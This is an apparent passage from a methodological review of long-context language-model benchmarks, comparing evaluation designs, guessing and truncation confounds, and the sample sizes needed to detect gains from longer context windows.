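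Even here, few questions needed a long window. Half of the Opus conversations without compaction stayed under about 14,000 tokens. Similarly, *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* reports that successful software repair runs typically stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens and that longer runs failed more often. Harder bugs presumably take longer to fix, so the length may not have caused the failures.

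### Shortcut or skilled reading?

Selective reading can be a shortcut. Belcak and colleagues attribute their perfect needle scores partly to words that the question shares with the hidden sentence. Banerjee and colleagues use a test without that overlap, in which a question asks which character cannot eat brandade. The relevant line says that Stuart has been vegan for years, so a search for "brandade" finds nothing, and a reader has to know that brandade contains fish. For harder questions of this type, a similarity search had to return about a fifth of a million-character text to be sure of including all the evidence. None of the seven long-input benchmarks that Belcak and colleagues used was designed to remove this overlap, so their results don't show how well selective reading would work without it.

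Selective reading can also be competent long-range reasoning. A lawyer with a 700-page contract finds the relevant clause, notices a defined term and turns to the definition. The second search depends on what the first one found, as in MuSiQue's chained questions. If a selective reader ties with a model that reads the full input, the benchmark therefore does not reward a long context window, but it may still test long-range reasoning.

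To tell whether an agent found an answer in the documents or recalled it, one has to look at its searches, and even these can mislead. Cao and colleagues print an abridged record of a coding agent looking for a professional gamer. The clues were the gamer's possible birth years, the game's release date and a developer whose founder had married a parenting expert. The agent first searched for "Riot Games" and "Brandon Beck", neither of which was in the question, so it had probably recalled or guessed them. It then searched for Beck's wife, relying on a name it had supplied itself, and checked a player's details against the documents only later.

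## Which evaluation designs isolate the use of distant text?

No single design isolates the use of distant text. Researchers can separate memory, searching and reasoning by giving a model the same question with different amounts of text, and they can test the effect of distance by moving the evidence within an input of fixed length. Each design leaves open some other explanation of the score, so a convincing test has to combine several.

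### The same question with four different inputs

An agent's search record may not settle whether it found an answer or remembered it. A more direct check is to take the text away. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, put every question to a model four times: with no text, with the whole input, with three chunks that a keyword search picked from the input, and with only the gold passages. The results combine into one ratio:

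share recovered = (S_context − S_none) / (S_gold − S_none)

S_none is the closed-book score, S_gold is the score with gold evidence, and S_context is the score with the whole input or the retrieved chunks. The ratio measures how much of the benefit of the gold passages remains when the model has to find them in a longer text or a search has to retrieve them.

Suppose two models both score 0.70 with the gold passages and 0.60 with the whole document, so a leaderboard would rank them as equal. One has a closed-book score (with no text) of 0.10, so it recovers 0.50 of a possible 0.60, a share of 0.83. The other has a closed-book score of 0.50, so it recovers only 0.10 of a possible 0.20, a share of 0.50.

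The ratio is invalid when the gold-evidence score is no higher than the closed-book score, because the evidence then gives no benefit to recover. This happens when the model knows or can guess the answers, or when the gold passages leave out something useful from the surrounding text. A very small benefit makes the ratio unstable. With a closed-book score of 0.50 and a gold-evidence score of 0.52, one more correct answer in 100 changes the ratio by 0.5.

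Xia tested five open models on 200 HotpotQA questions. In the table, scores are F1 × 100.

| Model | No text | Three chunks | Whole input | Gold passages | Share recovered, three chunks | Share recovered, whole input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.1 | 59.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.1 | 55.8 | 68.9 | 79.5 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Gemma3-12B | 29.1 | 56.1 | 66.8 | 79.1 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
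| Llama3.1-8B | 28.2 | 55.2 | 64.9 | 76.1 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-Small3.1-24B | 35.2 | 59.2 | 74.4 | 83.0 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The shares differ slightly from what the score columns would give because Xia calculated a share for each group of similar questions, limited it to between 0 and 1, and averaged the valid shares. For the first three models, 9 or 10 of the 38 groups were invalid. These groups contained only 13 to 16 of the 200 questions, all of them comparison questions, which often have only two possible answers.

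All five models got most of the benefit of the gold passages when given the whole input, so the distractors hurt their performance fairly little. The three-chunk search did worse because it often missed a supporting paragraph. Giving the models 16 chunks from a stronger search narrowed the gap but did not close it. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar dataset, the whole input gave them less of that benefit, between 0.37 and 0.61.

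The protocol can't detect the single-paragraph shortcut. A model that used only the paragraph about bonobos would still fail the bonobo question with no text and answer it correctly with either the gold passages or the whole input, for a share of 1. Detecting the shortcut requires a fifth input with one gold paragraph missing, which the DiRe test supplies.

### Did the models receive the whole input?

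Xia also ran the protocol on synthetic questions, with inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and the evidence placed in each tenth of the input in turn. Qwen3-14B's share fell from 0.98 at 4,000 tokens to 0.62 at 8,000, 0.30 at 16,000 and 0.15 at 32,000. At 32,000 tokens, the share was zero when the evidence was in any of the first eight tenths, 0.50 when it was in the ninth and 1.00 when it was in the last. Xia interprets this as a collapse in the model's use of long inputs.

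Truncated inputs could also explain these scores. Multiplying each share by the input length gives about 4,900 tokens at 8,000 and 4,800 at both 16,000 and 32,000. The scores would look almost exactly like this if the software had passed on only about the last 4,800 tokens of every input. Qwen2.5-14B shows nearly the same pattern. The cause is uncertain, because Xia set the window to 32,768 tokens, which should have prevented any cut in the shorter inputs. A test can't measure long-range use if the model never received the evidence, and researchers can rule this out by recording how many tokens the model processed.

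This problem probably doesn't affect the HotpotQA results, because each question's ten paragraphs total far fewer than 4,800 tokens. For the same reason, the results provide little evidence about long inputs.

### The same task at different lengths

*100-LongBench* builds its inputs to a chosen length because short and long documents usually come with different questions. For each question, it takes the article that contains the answer, adds other articles of the same kind until the input is nearly the chosen length, and shuffles them. The added articles are therefore ones that people might also ask questions about. The benchmark has eight tasks, including finding a value, counting passages, answering questions and summarising, with 100 samples per task at each length. For question answering, it drops questions that models can answer without the text.

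Its metric, LongScore, compares the score at a given length with the model's base ability, its average on the shortest inputs:

LongScore = (score at that length − base ability) / base ability

| Model | Base ability | Average score, 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | Average LongScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4 |
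| Llama3.2-1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8 |

The average score ranks the models in the same order as base ability, so it doesn't help identify which one handles length best. LongScore ranks Llama3.1-8B first because that model keeps the largest share of its short-input score on long inputs. This is useful for comparing ways to extend a context window, but someone who just needs correct answers would still choose Qwen2.5-14B, which scored higher on average even on the long inputs.

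Testing at controlled lengths also reveals differences that a mixture of lengths hides. Two methods of extending a model's context window, PI and NTK, scored about the same on LongBench, where most inputs are short. On *100-LongBench*, their scores were within about a point of each other except on the longest inputs, where PI scored 0.4 and NTK scored 12.9.

LongScore also has weaknesses. Llama3.2-1B comes second although its scores are about half those of Qwen2.5-14B, and a model that starts low has fewer points to lose. According to the paper, the metric becomes erratic when base ability is poor. It can also be noisy for a stronger model. Llama3.1-8B's score for looking up a value was 28% higher at 64,000 tokens than its base ability, and it is hard to see why extra text would make the task easier. If the questions differ between lengths, some of that increase is sampling error, which using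 the same questions at every length would reduce.

LongScore also doesn't subtract the closed-book score. If a model scores 60 on short inputs, 50 on long ones and 50 with no text, the long input didn't improve its score, yet its LongScore of −17% looks like a modest loss. The question filter is meant to prevent this.

### Different tasks at the same length

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) kept the lengths the same and varied the task. For retrieval, Qwen3-8B had to find four hidden strings. For aggregation, it had to identify the most common words in the input, and for tracking, it had to follow a variable through six dependent steps scattered across the input. (A two-step version might set A to 7 on one page and B to A on another, then ask for B.) Each cell in the table is the number of correct trials out of 30.

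| Input length (tokens) | Retrieval | Aggregation | Six-step tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| 16,000 | 30 | 29 | 9 |
| 28,000 | 30 | 27 | 10 |

This model failed the tracking task 70% of the time at 16,000 tokens, although a hidden-string test alone would suggest that it can use 28,000 tokens perfectly. Its perfect score on the tracking task at 2,000 tokens shows that it can follow six steps when they are close together.

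Thirty trials are enough to establish a fall from 30 correct answers to 9, but not much else. The drop from 29 to 27 in aggregation could easily be chance, and a model that is right 90% of the time would get a perfect score in about one of every 24 sets of 30 trials. The tasks also came from different generators with different scoring rules. Verma left out the tracking result at 8,000 tokens because the records for it disagreed, so the decline starts between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens.

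An earlier retrieval test, since discarded, gave 25% with four hidden strings and 85% with eight, even though more strings should mean more work. The program had placed more of the eight strings near the end of the input, where the model found them more easily. The replacement test kept the string positions fixed.

The larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B scored 30 out of 30 on six-step tracking at every length tested up to 28,000 tokens. This makes it more suspicious that Qwen3-14B appeared to lose 70% of the benefit of its evidence at 16,000 tokens in Xia's test, although the two tests used different tasks and software.

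These profiles apply to a model that reads the whole input at once. An agent with search commands could follow the variable from one name to the next, so the failure at 16,000 tokens doesn't mean that the task needs a long context window.

### Taking away the document, or part of it

Natural documents are harder to control, so designers of benchmarks that use them rely on probes that remove one source of information at a time. *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) has 1,462 four-option questions about 94 complete online discussions from Hacker News, Stack Exchange and Reddit, with a median length of about 73,000 tokens. One question asks where in a debate on middle-class alienation the longest chain of replies shifts from class and privilege to how companies share out wages. Words such as "class" and "wages" appear throughout, so searching for them doesn't find the shift.

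The table gives the average accuracy of 18 models. Guessing scores 25%.

| Input | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer options only | 31.5 |
| Title and opening post, no replies | 35.4 |
| Question, no discussion | 38.0 |
| Whole discussion, comments in random order | 40.4 |
| Whole discussion | 43.9 |
| Only the part marked as relevant | 55.0 |
| People, whole discussion | 72.4 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that wording and topic are not enough to answer the questions, and the average with the options alone is indeed 12 points below the average with the whole discussion. But the question-only score is a fairer comparison, and it is only 5.9 points below. Models scored 18.9 points above chance with the whole discussion and 13 points above it with no discussion, so about two-thirds of their advantage over chance didn't depend on the text. The ratio from Xia, with 38.0 as the closed-book score,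 is (43.9 − 38.0) / (55.0 − 38.0), or 0.35.

This result probably reflects the models' limitations more than a fault in the questions, because people did far better. Averages also hide how well the strongest models did. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 63.0% with a prompt that told it to eliminate wrong options first, and the discussion probably raised its score by much more than six points.

The gold-evidence condition also helps separate the difficulty of finding the relevant text from the difficulty of interpreting it. On 510 of the questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 63.1% without help and 66.7% when it received only the relevant part of the discussion. It scored 81.4% when it received the whole discussion with every comment already classified according to the question's criterion, and 98.6% with both kinds of help. Most of its difficulty therefore lay in judging what individual comments meant,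 which is hard at any length, and only a small part in finding the right region. The classified comments nearly reveal the answer, so the 98.6% mainly confirms that the questions are answerable.

### Filtering out questions that models can guess

A closed-book filter removes questions that a model can answer without the document. *RECON* generates fictional criminal, medical and financial case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, and its filter removed 190 of the 1,604 questions (11.8%). The closed-book score on the remaining questions was 5.7%, and the best model with the whole file in its context window scored 22.4%.

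Models can't have memorized cases newly generated by a program, so the filter mostly removes questions that are easy to guess. It also removes some that models answer correctly by luck. If three models chose at random among four options, at least two would be correct on about 16% of questions, which is enough for removal. The real share is lower because many *RECON* questions are in formats that are harder to guess, and models can abstain. Still, some of the 190 removed questions were probably good.

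Filtering also makes the three models' closed-book scores too low, since the questions left are mostly ones they failed. Other models may do better on those questions, so it is safer to filter and then report a closed-book score for every model under test.

### Checking that every clue is necessary

A closed-book filter doesn't measure how many passages a question needs. *WildTrace* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly. Its 481 tasks use 214 real documents, mostly technical incident reports and little-known fiction, ranging from under 128,000 tokens to more than a million. Language models and rules pick out facts in a document and the links between them before any questions are written.

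Each candidate question then has to pass several checks. In one, the checker leaves out each clue in turn, and the question fails if the remaining clues still determine the answer. In another, the checker tries each clue alone. Others test whether the document supports the answer and whether a strong reader can answer from the clues. A no-document test rejected 38% of candidates, about three times the share that *RECON* removed, as one would expect when the text is real and models may have trained on it. Of 3,506 candidates, 481 passed all the checks.

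One task requires comparing two episodes, in a work of fiction of about 950,000 tokens, in which missing letters make an innocent person look guilty. In one, an aunt burns the letters that would have cleared a young sailor, Jack Tanerton. In the other, Mamie Lee's marriage is in doubt until her husband comes back from the war with the certificate. The episodes are about 9% and 80% of the way through the book, so about 670,000 tokens separate them. The answer has to contrast deliberate suppression of letters with lost contact, so it needs information from both episodes.

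This is about as close as any benchmark comes to the definition of long-range reasoning, but the scoring makes that reasoning hard to measure. Three language models grade each answer against a list of points and give partial credit. On the question about the letters, GPT-5.1 covered the suppressed letters but missed much of Mamie Lee's story, and still got 45.7 out of 100. The best overall score, 75.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, is an average of scores like this one, so it doesn't measure how often a model made the connection. MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 28.9, partly because it scored zero on documents that exceeded its context window.

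The leave-one-out check shows only that no clue in the chosen set is redundant given the others. A long novel may repeat the same fact 200 pages later, so a model could miss the chosen passage and still answer correctly. To rule this out, the checker would have to delete the clue from the full document and ask the question again. Chen and colleagues also tested only models that read whole documents, leaving retrieval and agents for later work, so it isn't known whether an agent with a small window and good notes could do as well.

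### Planted or natural evidence?

Chen and colleagues argue that a model can learn to spot planted facts without learning to read a long report, because an inserted sentence may differ in style from the text around it, share words with the question or sit in a predictable place. In their documents, the original writer of the report or novel placed every passage, and the irrelevant passages are as plausible as the relevant ones.

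*RECON* argues, by contrast, that nobody knows the true structure of a found document. Its generator builds a graph of which fact depends on which and writes the case file from that, so the number of steps behind each answer is known exactly. When models received the graph instead of the story, they reconstructed every chain of three or four steps but only half of those with ten, although the decline between those lengths was not steady. Retrieval systems found all the necessary evidence for 782 questions but answered only 20.6% of them correctly. Giving the systems only that evidence raised the figure to 36.1%, and presenting it as structured data raised it to 56.8%. Poor searching, the difficulty of reading a narrative and the difficulty of the reasoning therefore all contributed to the errors, and the contribution of each can be estimated.

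Planted evidence seems better for the narrow question of whether distance matters, because a researcher can move a planted fact 50,000 tokens and leave everything else alone. With natural text, documents of different lengths come with different questions. Chen and colleagues put at least eight tasks of each type into every length group up to a million tokens, but several models still scored better in some groups than in the next shorter group, perhaps only because the longer groups had easier questions.

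Natural evidence is also needed, because a weakness on invented case files may not matter for incident reports, or the reverse. People given only the relevant entries from *RECON* answered 63.3% of a sample of 60 questions correctly, compared with 46.7% for GPT-5.1. When even people given the evidence miss more than a third of the questions, a model's low score has a lot to do with the difficulty of the puzzles. A benchmark that uses planted evidence for its main measurement and a smaller natural set as a check would get most of the benefit of both.

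### A design for a new dataset

Suppose researchers want to know what a 128,000-token window adds over an 8,000-token one. They build a dataset from the minutes of invented town councils, so no model can have learned the answers in training. Each question requires two facts, like the earlier one about the ferry owner and the bridge. "Which member voted on a project that affected their own business?" is better than a yes-or-no version, because guessing on the latter would be right half the time.

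Each question appears in inputs of 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 120,000 tokens, padded with more meeting minutes from the same town. The padding must not add a second correct answer. The 4,000-token inputs fit in both windows and serve as a control. The longer inputs overflow the shorter window. The researchers should log the number of tokens each model processed.

**Distance between the facts.** In the 120,000-token inputs, the member's business interest and the vote are 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 tokens apart. A well-placed 8,000-token window could hold both facts only at the shortest distance. Moving the facts also changes how close they are to the end of the input, which was the flaw in the discarded test by Verma. Asking about each fact separately in the same inputs ("What business does Ada Hale own?" and "How did she vote?") addresses this. If a model answers both of these questions but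 fails the combined one, and does so more often as the distance grows, it is having trouble connecting the facts. If it also fails the single questions, it is having trouble finding them.

**Baselines.** The inverted and paired datasets described earlier showed how much a result depends on what the short-window model receives, so one baseline is not enough. These are the scores to report alongside the full-document score.

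| Input | What it means if the score is close to the full-document score |
|---|---|
| No document | The model can guess the answers, or the questions give them away |
| First 8,000 tokens | The opening is enough |
| Full document with one of the two facts deleted | One fact is enough |
| About 2,000 tokens from one search | The task is mostly searching |
| Repeated searches with an 8,000-token window | The task may need long-range reasoning but does not need a long window |
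| Only the two facts | Length costs the model little |

The audit behind PRELUDE showed that the first row is worth the small effort, even for material that should be unknown. A smaller set of real minutes, published after the models were trained, can then show whether the results carry over. People would write the questions for this set, and the leave-one-out check would screen them.

**Number of documents.** Testing both models on the same documents saves a great deal of work, because only the documents on which exactly one of the two is right can separate them. If d is the share of such documents and g is the gain, the number needed is roughly

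n = 7.85 × d / g²

The 7.85 comes from the usual standard in such tests, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. For a gain of 2 points (g = 0.02), the test needs about 2,000 long documents if the models disagree in this way on 10% of them, about 1,000 if they disagree on 5%, and about 3,900 if they disagree on 20%. Testing the two models on separate sets of documents would take about 6,000 documents per model if their accuracies were 80% and 82%.

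Only long documents count towards these totals. If 14% of the documents in a collection are long, as in IMDB, it takes about 14,000 documents to get 2,000 long ones. IMDB's test half has about 3,500 long reviews, enough to detect a 2-point gain on them if researchers scored them separately. The same gain would add less than 0.3 points to the overall accuracy that papers usually report. Most recent benchmarks are much too small. With disagreement on 20% of questions, the smallest reliably detectable gain is about 5.6 points on LongBench v2, which has 503 questions, and about 12.5 points on AA-LCR, which has 100.

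Asking several questions about each document reduces the reading and writing involved, but each question then adds less evidence, since a model that misreads a document may get several of its questions wrong. With m questions per document and a correlation of r between the results on any two of them, a test needs 1 + (m − 1) × r times as many questions as it would with one question per document. If r is 0.1, a test with ten questions per document needs 3,800 questions on 380 documents to match 2,000 documents with one question each. The 1,414 questions left in *RECON* come from only 24 case files, about 59 per file. At the same correlation, they are equivalent to about 200 independent questions, too few to detect a gain of 2 points.
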